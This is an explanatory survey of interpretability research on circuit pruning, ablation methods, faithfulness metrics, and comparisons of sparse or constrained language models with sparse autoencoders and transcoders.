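The full model, with a width of 3,072, gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mainly match the pronoun to the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starting points and orders of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the threshold Gao and colleagues use. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed a different rule from the full model.

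The failure is serious because all 77 circuits look acceptable by the usual measure. It also means two researchers could prune the same model and report opposite rules.

The wrong rule may still be a minor part of the model. If both rules contribute, they favor the same answer on opposite-gender prompts and different answers on same-gender ones, which would explain the fall from 89% to 81%. In log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, those probabilities are about 2.1 and 1.5, which fits a contribution of about 1.8 from the right rule, with about 0.3 from the wrong rule added in the first case and subtracted in the second. Pruning would then have isolated a weak mechanism and made it look like the main one. Same-gender prompts could also be harder for some other reason.

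### The effect of normalisation

A transformer rescales its final activations to a standard size before producing its logits. Drori found that pruning shrinks the activations, so this rescaling amplifies them more in the circuit than in the full model.

For example, suppose ten nodes each contribute 0.5 towards the right answer and the final activations have a size of 10. Dividing by that size reduces their total contribution from 5 to 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and the size falls to 1, that node's contribution is still 0.5 after division, the same as all ten had together before pruning. Dividing by the original size of 10 would reduce it to 0.05.

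Drori tested this by freezing the normalisation, running the full model first and reusing its scales in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so amplification explains much of why the circuits found without freezing were so small.

Freezing did not reliably fix the wrong-rule problem. With freezing, circuits from the width-3,072 model did better on same-gender prompts, but those from the width-1,024 model did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

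After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, because the circuits' probabilities are often badly calibrated. This step could strengthen a weak signal even if the normalisation were frozen. They say it's unclear whether the step is justified in general.

### The dispute over mean ablation

Drori mainly replaced the activations of pruned nodes with zero (zero ablation), while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages (mean ablation). If a node's activation always lies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, mean ablation changes it by at most 1, but zero ablation changes it by at least 4. Zero ablation can therefore push the rest of the network much further from its normal state, which makes it easier for pruning to produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

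Drori chose zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. Another researcher commented on the post that they generally found mean ablation to give smaller circuits, so the difference may depend on the model or the tasks.

The replication is therefore strong evidence against pruning with zero ablation and weaker evidence against the original results. Repeating the nonsense task with mean ablation would help settle how far the criticism extends. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising.

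Gao and colleagues had anticipated several objections to mean ablation:

- **Unusual activations.** Averages can put the network into a state that never occurs on real text. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the deleted nodes, and that even then it should harm performance much more often than it helps.
- **Unpredictable effects.** They expect these to add noise and make the interpretability score worse on average, which would not exaggerate interpretability.
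- **Lost variation.** A deleted node may carry information that the model needs. They point out that their circuits also pass the necessity test.

The first reply is reasonable for deletions chosen at random. But pruning selects deletions because they help, so helpful cases that are rare among random deletions may be common among the circuits it finds. The necessity test gives evidence that the circuit matters, but it can't show what the circuit does in the full model. In the cancellation example, removing the circuit would reduce the margin even though the explanation leaves out two important nodes.

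Gao and colleagues make a better case against activation patching, a popular alternative that replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt. In their variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never changes it and can't reveal that the model needs to copy the name. Mean ablation removes that information, so the circuit must include the copying step. In early experiments, they got good scores more easily with patching but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

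### What causal scrubbing requires

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a stricter way to test an explanation. The method replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent, and then checks whether the behaviour survives. As Gao and colleagues apply it to circuits, it has two conditions:

1. **Values with the same meaning are interchangeable.** If a channel is supposed to indicate only that a string opened with a double quotation mark, its value in one double-quoted string should work in any other.
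2. **Irrelevant nodes can take any normal value.** If a node is outside the circuit, replacing its activation with one from an unrelated text shouldn't matter.

Mean ablation tests a weaker version of the second condition, because it tries only one value per node. Suppose nodes A and B are active on the same half of all texts, where they contribute +3 and −3, and contribute nothing on the other half. Their averages are +1.5 and −1.5, which cancel, so the circuit with a margin of 2 passes. If each node instead gets a value from a separately chosen text, there are four equally likely results:

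| A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| +3 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | −3 | −1 |
| +3 | −3 | 2 |

The model gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, which reveals that A and B matter.

Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The on-off test showed that the circuits satisfy the first condition on some tasks but not all. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argue that the loss of faithfulness from using averages is "not so bad", but say that full confidence will need some form of causal scrubbing. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

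It is hard to know how much faithfulness a useful explanation needs. As another measure, Drori ranked the full model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits scored badly. But the missing nodes were often active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects they only keep activations in a normal range, in which case leaving them out may be harmless.

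### Random and adversarial subsets

A comment on Drori's post proposes deleting only some of the nodes outside the circuit. Once the circuit is chosen, an optimisation procedure acts as an adversary, picking which of these nodes to delete so that the loss is as high as possible. If two of them, A and B, cancel each other out, the circuit fails this test because the adversary can delete A and leave B in place. A milder version deletes a random subset.

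Bushnaq and colleagues built both versions into a method for analysing dense models. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 simple parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. A second network estimates how important each part $c$ is on a given input, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The test multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ that satisfies

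$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training penalises any difference between the model's original output and its output with the altered weights, for random and adversarial choices of $m_c$.

On average, about 205 parts were important at each token. With random choices for the others, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about what the original model had reached 27% of the way through its training. The results were much worse with an adversary, and depended on how long it searched:

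| Adversary's search steps | Difference from the original predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A KL divergence of zero means identical predictions. At 0.83, a token that the original model would choose typically becomes less than half as likely, and at the values in the last two rows, the predictions have collapsed. The claim "robust to adversarial ablation" is therefore incomplete without the adversary's strength.

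An explanation that fails against a very strong adversary isn't necessarily wrong. For example, if half of the nodes outside a circuit each add 0.01 to the margin and the other half each subtract 0.01, each node has little effect alone, and their combined effect is zero.

| Nodes outside the circuit | Typical change if each is deleted with 50% probability | Change if an adversary deletes all the positive ones |
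|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | −5 |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | −20 |

A circuit with a margin of 2 easily survives random deletion but fails against the adversary at both sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. In their evaluation, the adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit noise specific to a single input.

The example also shows that the same adversarial test could be much stricter for a wide model than for a narrow one. If each node's noise stays the same, the adversary's effect grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number. Random subsets therefore seem better for measuring a trend across sizes, perhaps with a limited adversary as a second check.

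### Scores that depend on the method

Researchers studying dense models had already found that faithfulness scores are fragile. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested a circuit that Faumi later used, the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name.

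The score is the percentage of the full model's margin that the circuit recovers. The original study reported 87%. The score rose when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole nodes, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Some combinations gave scores far above 100%, which means the circuit's margin for the right name was much larger than the full model's.

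Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. In this invented case there are two prompts:

| | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 80% or 125% |

Dividing one average margin by the other gives 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong about both prompts. Miller and colleagues found large variation of this kind between real prompts, so a study should report the spread of scores as well as the average.

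Ablation methods can produce different circuits for the same model because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing the activation with one from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Both circuits are correct, but only the first includes the step that works out positions, so edge counts from different methods can't be compared.

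### What newer tests have added

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to published circuits and found that two of them were larger than necessary, since removing 20% of their edges made little difference.

Li and Subramani argue that circuits should be tested for consistency and specificity as well as necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter across different examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than others. Li and Subramani tested five dense models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For each example they selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

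When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's selection, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but coverage fell to 3.9%. These figures come from one of two scoring methods, and the circuits that the two methods produced for the same task had little in common.

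Li and Subramani did not test weight-sparse models, whose neurons may behave differently. Gao and colleagues' pruning learns one set of nodes for all the prompts in a task, so it can't show whether the same nodes matter for each prompt. It would be easy to check whether a circuit is specific to its task, for example by removing the string-closing circuit and seeing whether the model can still count brackets.

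### The comparison that nobody seems to have repeated

No published study appears to have used a stricter test of faithfulness to compare sparse and dense models at more than one size. Drori's sparse models differ in size, but the comparison used ordinary pruning, and width, sparsity and the number of nonzero parameters all changed together.

Yan and colleagues ran the closest later test. They trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 26.77 million nonzero weights outside the embeddings, and compared it with a dense GPT-2 whose matrices they rewrote as products of sparse ones. The two models had nearly equal prediction losses. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were broadly comparable. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuits hardly lowered its margin and sometimes raised it, so those circuits were not necessary for the behaviour.

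This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the earlier work. Yan and colleagues chose units with a quick estimate of their importance, and Gao and colleagues had found that such estimates give much larger circuits than learned pruning. The sparse model was also only about 68% zeros and had no limit on its activations. The study used mean ablation, and it tested only one model size, so it can't show whether faithfulness changes as models grow.

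Drori suggests choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. For claim (c), researchers would have to do this at several widths. These invented circuit sizes, for models with the same prediction loss, show why one width isn't enough:

| Test | Narrow sparse model | Wide sparse model |
|---|---|---|
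| Mean ablation | 100 nodes | 50 nodes |
| Stricter test, first possible result | 300 nodes | 150 nodes |
| Stricter test, second possible result | 150 nodes | 150 nodes |

The first result would mean that every circuit is three times larger than it seemed, but that the wide model is still easier to interpret. The second would mean that the wide model's advantage came entirely from the pruning. A replication at only one of the two widths would show larger circuits but could not distinguish between these results.

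## Comparisons with dense models and sparse autoencoders

A small, faithful circuit or a high explanation score is evidence that a constraint helps interpretability only if an ordinary model would have had a larger circuit or a lower score. Claim (b), that a constrained model stays more interpretable than an ordinary one as it grows, therefore depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison, and on whether researchers may first decompose that model with an SAE or a transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

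### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Dense model with equal loss | Is the constrained model easier to read at the same capability? |
| Dense model with equal width | Does the constraint help beyond the effect of having more neurons? |
| Dense model with equal compute | What does a developer with a fixed budget gain? |
| Dense model with the same extra training | Did the constraint change the score, or the training that came with it? |
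| Dense model read through an SAE or transcoder | Is it better to build the restriction in or to add a tool afterwards? |

Constraining a model to be interpretable usually raises its loss, so a dense model with the same loss tends to be smaller. It has fewer neurons to keep features apart, which makes it fairly easy to beat on interpretability. A dense model of the same width has as many neurons, but its loss is lower and it may represent more features. Equal compute is the hardest comparison for weight-sparse transformers, because they need much more compute than dense models.

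The SAE in the last row is the realistic alternative to a constraint for someone who wants to understand a model. It works on models that already exist, and it doesn't change their performance if researchers only use it to read activations. However, its features may not be the ones the model computes with, a problem that a constrained model avoids.

### The Sparse Transformer's score

Korznikov and colleagues compared their Sparse Transformer with dense models of equal loss and of equal width. The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels, and its TopK rule keeps 8 neurons active per layer. The researchers trained every model in the study from the same random seed and on the same data in the same order, about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-4.

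For each model, GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then used the descriptions to classify 20 texts per neuron, half of which activated it. The last column applies the chance correction, so guessing scores 0.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.13 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.21 |
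| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.33 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% gain over the loss-matched model (0.866 against 0.605). After the correction, the Sparse Transformer's score is about 3.5 times the loss-matched model's. This ratio is imprecise because the loss-matched model scores close to chance, but even the least favourable ends of the two intervals give a ratio of about two.

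The TopK model keeps about three quarters of its lead over the width-matched dense model, so most of the lead comes from the TopK rule. The two models also use roughly the same compute, because a TopK layer computes all 8,192 activations before picking the largest 8. A developer with enough compute for the wide dense model could therefore use a TopK model instead and get neurons that are much more readable, but with a higher loss.

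The sparse neurons may be easier to score partly because each is active on only one token in 1,024 on average, while a dense model has no such limit. Rare, specific units can score well even in random networks, as Heap and colleagues found for SAE features. The study did not score an untrained Sparse Transformer, which would show how much of the 0.866 comes from rarity.

Judging by the 20 neurons that the researchers inspected by hand, many seem to keep some of their meaning when they activate weakly. One responds strongly to "lesson" in "learned a lesson". At a tenth of its peak activation, half of the examples shown are still on "lesson", and the other half are on "that" in "learned that", which is close in meaning. Another activates on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but its weakest activations are on ordinary words such as "it" and "in", with no obvious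 surprise afterward.

The table's main gap is that it has no row for an SAE. In the *Sanity Checks* study, an SAE on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.90 on a similar test. That test used different texts and a different choice of examples, so the score isn't comparable with 0.866, but it is too high to assume that the Sparse Transformer would score higher than an SAE. Training an SAE on the loss-matched dense model and scoring its features in the same way would show which scores higher for models of this size.

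### Circuits for single prompts

The same study extracted circuits from the Sparse Transformer for individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserves it. They used two ratios:

$$F = \frac{P(\text{circuit alone})}{P(\text{full model})} \qquad C = \frac{P(\text{model without circuit})}{P(\text{full model})}$$

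Here $P$ is the probability of the predicted word, and the deleted neurons are set to zero. A good circuit has $F$ near 1 and $C$ near 0.

Eleven neurons were enough to predict the word "eat". Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a named character or to hunger, and the later ones promote verbs. When the researchers forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely, which is consistent with their interpretation of the neuron.

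They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached an $F$ of 0.95, with a median of 12 neurons. The individual results vary a lot:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for F of 0.95 | C at that size |
|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.20 |
| table | 19 | 0.01 |
| door | 49 | 0.02 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 |

Three neurons can produce "mirror" on their own, but without them the model keeps 91% of its confidence in that word. Other neurons must also support it, so the three-neuron circuit leaves out most of the mechanism.

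These circuits are easier to keep small than those of Gao and colleagues, which have to work on every prompt in a task. They also contain only MLP neurons, so the attention layers appear to run as usual. The TopK rule also limits how many neurons can matter. With 8 active neurons per token in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt can involve at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons.

The last point also weakens the study's control, in which removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. If the researchers drew those neurons from the whole model, most draws would contain none that were active on the prompt. Random *active* neurons would be a fairer control. This part of the study shows that the Sparse Transformer has compact circuits for single predictions, but it can't show that they are smaller than a dense model's because it didn't include a dense model.

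### Grading SAEs against known neurons

Korznikov and colleagues then used the constrained model to evaluate SAEs and transcoders, reversing the usual comparison. The output of a Sparse Transformer's MLP layer is a sum of 8 known directions, one per active neuron. SAEs are designed for exactly this structure, so a perfect SAE would recover those directions.

They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, the same numbers as the layer itself. They then found the closest learned direction $r_j$ for each of the $N$ true directions $u_i$, and averaged the similarities:

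$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because with so many directions, one will be fairly close to any target by chance. The SAE did better than chance, but its directions were still far from those of the true neurons, even though its reconstruction error was only about 4%.

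The transcoder also outperformed the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active features to 4 or 16 and when they tried two other sparsity rules. They attribute this to the transcoder's task. An SAE can use any set of directions that adds up to the right output, while a transcoder must also determine from the layer's input when each direction should be active.

The transcoder has another advantage in this test because it has nearly the same form as the layer it imitates. Changing the sparsity rule makes the match less exact but keeps the general design. An ordinary dense layer would be harder to imitate, but it has no known features to check the results against. The test also treats each neuron as a true feature, so if the Sparse Transformer represents some concepts with pairs of neurons, an SAE that correctly found those pairs would get a lower score.

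With those reservations, the result means that explanation scores alone are not enough to compare a constrained model with an SAE, because an SAE's features can be easy to describe without being the parts that the model uses. A constrained model with a slightly lower explanation score than a dense model with an SAE may still be the better choice for someone who wants to know how the model works. A comparison should therefore report both how readable the SAE's features are and how accurately the SAE represents the dense model.

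A related experiment shows why a dense model's neurons score so badly. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Most of each sparse neuron's activity ended up on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts, time expressions, verbs after "they" and the words that follow "together". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. This is direct evidence that compression creates polysemantic neurons, though a dense layer that learned language by itself might organise its features differently.

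### Dense neurons as a basis for circuits

A dense model's neurons can form compact circuits even if each neuron is hard to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies underrated neurons. Those studies compared SAE features with an MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations.

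They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They measured a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remained after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. Using activations instead of outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller and closed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's effect over several steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input, so that a single backward pass gives the neuron's effect. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and about as small as circuits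 made of SAE features. Neurons also did well when the method couldn't compare each sentence with a matched one that takes the other verb.

A dense model with 8 billion parameters has compact circuits without a constraint or an SAE, so a small circuit in a constrained model is not impressive by itself. Gao and colleagues already counted individual neurons in their dense baseline, so their comparison doesn't have the flaw that Arora and colleagues identified. But the two groups used different search methods, and no one seems to have used the same search on constrained and dense models for the agreement task.

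Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 edges, or connections, to reach a faithfulness of 80%. The average circuits in the weight-sparse transformers had roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The models, tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but 200 neurons can clearly have far more connections than a person could check. Weight sparsity may therefore still be valuable, even if dense circuits need few neurons.

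A small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for capitals. Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

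These tests support the interpretation of the chosen neurons, but the other 234 remain mostly unexplained. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The study found that circuits of dense neurons are about the same size as circuits of SAE features. The explanation scores, on which the Sparse Transformer did better, measure a different property.

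### Fewer weights without simpler decisions

The difference between counting connections and counting nodes also matters in vision models. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. A dense model received the same extra training, so the effect of sparsity can be separated from that of training.

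Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions about that class, including its mistakes, and Zhang trimmed every model's circuits to the same level of agreement. Zhang also made every normalisation step divide by at least as much as in the full model, to avoid the amplification problem that Drori found. Otherwise, the sparse models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's.

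The table shows results for the main classifier. Selectivity measures how well a unit separates one class from the others, with 0.5 as chance.

| Measure | Dense | Dense, extra training | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | slightly larger | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Neuron selectivity | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
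| SAE feature selectivity | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not tested |
| Attribution maps, gain over random | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The sparse models' weights separated into clearer groups, and their circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights. But this was only because the whole model had fewer weights. Counting weights alone would have made the sparse models look much simpler, even though their circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's.

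The extra training explains most of the drop in neuron selectivity. Neurons in the 70% sparse model are much less selective than those in the original dense model, but slightly more selective than those in a dense model that had the same extra training. Without that second comparison, the drop would have looked like an effect of sparsity. In another classifier, the sparse model's neurons were less selective than those in the dense model with extra training, so sparsity had no consistent effect.

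Attribution maps mark the pixels that supposedly drive a prediction. A common test is to delete the marked pixels and measure how fast the model's confidence falls, and a faster fall normally counts as evidence of a better map. The sparse models' confidence fell faster even when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, so their result on this test reflected greater fragility rather than better maps.

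The circuits seem to be meaningful. Removing 70% of a model's weights, with no extra training, cut its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Over all classes, restoring a class's own circuit recovered 93% of the confidence the model had lost in that class, while restoring as many weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%.

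These results weigh against making a trained model sparse, and less against training a model to be sparse from the start. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise the computation around the few connections available, whereas removing weights later leaves the original organisation in place. Drori's replication fits this idea, since its weight-sparse language models mostly had smaller circuits, even when size was measured in nodes. The obvious test would be to train the same classifier from scratch with sparse weights.

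### A constrained model that claims to beat SAEs

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to compare a constrained model directly with an SAE. Its model, MoE-X, is a mixture of experts, which splits each MLP layer into several smaller networks (the experts) and sends each token through only some of them. Together, the experts' neurons form one very wide layer in which most neurons are inactive.

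Two changes make the activations sparser. The experts use ReLU, and the router prefers experts that it expects to have few active neurons. It doesn't run them all to find out. If an expert has $D$ neurons whose inputs are roughly normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected number of active neurons is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The router can estimate this from summary statistics of the weights. In tests, its preferences closely tracked the experts' actual sparsity.

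Yang and colleagues first trained models on the text of chess games. The true state of the board is always known in chess, so they could test the models without written descriptions or a judge. To compute coverage, they found the unit that best detects each fact about the board and averaged those units' detection scores. Reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the board.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
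|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with softmax linear unit | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with ReLU experts | not given | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, and MoE-X has the best coverage and reconstruction scores. The ordinary mixture of experts already achieves most of the gain in coverage, and ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction. The special router adds about 0.01 to each score. The softmax linear unit did worse than the plain dense model, although human raters had preferred its neurons in Elhage and colleagues' study. The ranking of constraints can therefore depend on the test.

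The researchers matched the number of *active* parameters, so the dense layer has 4,096 neurons while MoE-X has 16,384, of which each token can use 4,096. This favors MoE-X on coverage, which uses the best unit for each fact, because the best of 16,384 units will tend to be better than the best of 4,096 even if the typical unit is no more readable. Comparing MoE-X with a dense model of 16,384 neurons would show how much of the gain comes from having more candidates.

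Preliminary experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that width could matter a lot. Widening a dense chess model's MLP layers fourfold raised its coverage to 0.53. Adding an SAE to the narrower model gave 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters, so a dense model can beat an SAE on coverage. The SAE's 0.45 is also higher than MoE-X's 0.428 in the table. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X beats the SAE when the total number of parameters is equal. Their claim must depend on larger versions, the reconstruction score or differences in set-up.

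A small and a medium MoE-X, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters, were trained on ordinary text. Detection scores were computed for 1,000 random units in each, using active examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The small MoE-X roughly matched the small GPT-2 with an SAE, and the medium one surpassed it. The comparison included no medium GPT-2 with an SAE, so the medium MoE-X's advantage was over an SAE on a smaller model.

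MoE-X clearly performed better, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). On a standard body of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for the small GPT-2 and 31.6 for the same GPT-2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. The MoE-X units were about as readable as the SAE's features, and they captured all of the model's computation.

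Detection scores rose from the small to the medium MoE-X, which favours claim (a), that interpretability stays high. This is one of the few results comparing a constrained language model at different sizes, but it covers only two models, and the researchers tested layer 8 of one and layer 16 of the other. The chess experiments are more useful for claim (b). MoE-X stayed ahead of dense models at every size tested, mainly on reconstruction, but the difference in the total number of neurons affects those comparisons too.

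### How far SAEs reach

One large advantage of SAEs over most constrained models is that researchers have used them on commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

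| Features in the SAE | Share that never activated in 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Some features were abstract. One responded to many kinds of error in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Increasing it made the model report an error in correct code, and suppressing it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. These examples were hand-picked, but the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write and test descriptions. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average.

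The neurons of a large dense model are therefore a weak baseline, because an SAE can beat them without any change to how the model trains. A constrained model that has beaten only this baseline, such as the Sparse Transformer, may not improve on what researchers can already do with an existing model.

Applying an SAE to a production model doesn't guarantee that the features it finds are accurate. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to check whether it reflects the model's computations. In the Sparse Transformer, an SAE explained far more of the variation than theirs did, but the directions it found were still well away from the true ones. That doesn't prove the features in Claude 3 Sonnet are wrong, and the steering results suggest that some of them affect the model's behavior. But nobody knows the true features of a production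 model, so the error can't be measured.

### Transcoders that skip steps

Transcoders, which researchers developed for studying circuits, are the stronger tool in the Sparse Transformer test. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses them to trace connections through MLP layers in a way that holds for all inputs, which is difficult with SAE features. A later version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature in one layer write directly to all later layers. Circuits are shorter as a result, because the same feature doesn't have to be repeated in every layer.

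They can also come out wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, demonstrates this with a tiny network built by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether the first two differ *and* the last two differ. The first layer checks each pair:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

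If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the pair's first neuron outputs 1 and its second outputs 0. If the two values in a pair are equal, both of its neurons output 0. The second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so its result is positive only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and it can't compute the answer without the second-layer neuron.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with four features for the input combinations where the answer is yes and four more for cases where a pair is equal. A researcher who trusted it would conclude that the network finds the answer in one step.

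Training favors this shortcut because the penalty for active features increases little when a feature has extra outputs. Suppose a feature writes to two layers with a strength of 1 each. One common penalty depends on the combined length of the two outputs, which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$, whereas the lengths for two separate features would add up to 2. If the penalty only counts active features, the second output doesn't increase it at all.

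The evidence from real models is indirect. The paper's longer online version reports that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for single layers had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. These results fit the theory, but the two kinds of transcoder for Gemma came from different projects, so other differences in training could partly explain the Gemma result.

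A commenter on the online version asked whether the shortcut matters if it always gives the same output, and proposed testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. If the shortcut gave wrong answers there, it would mislead anyone predicting the model's behaviour in new situations. The researchers replied that two different circuits could agree even on new inputs, and that a transcoder is meant to explain how the original model solves the task.

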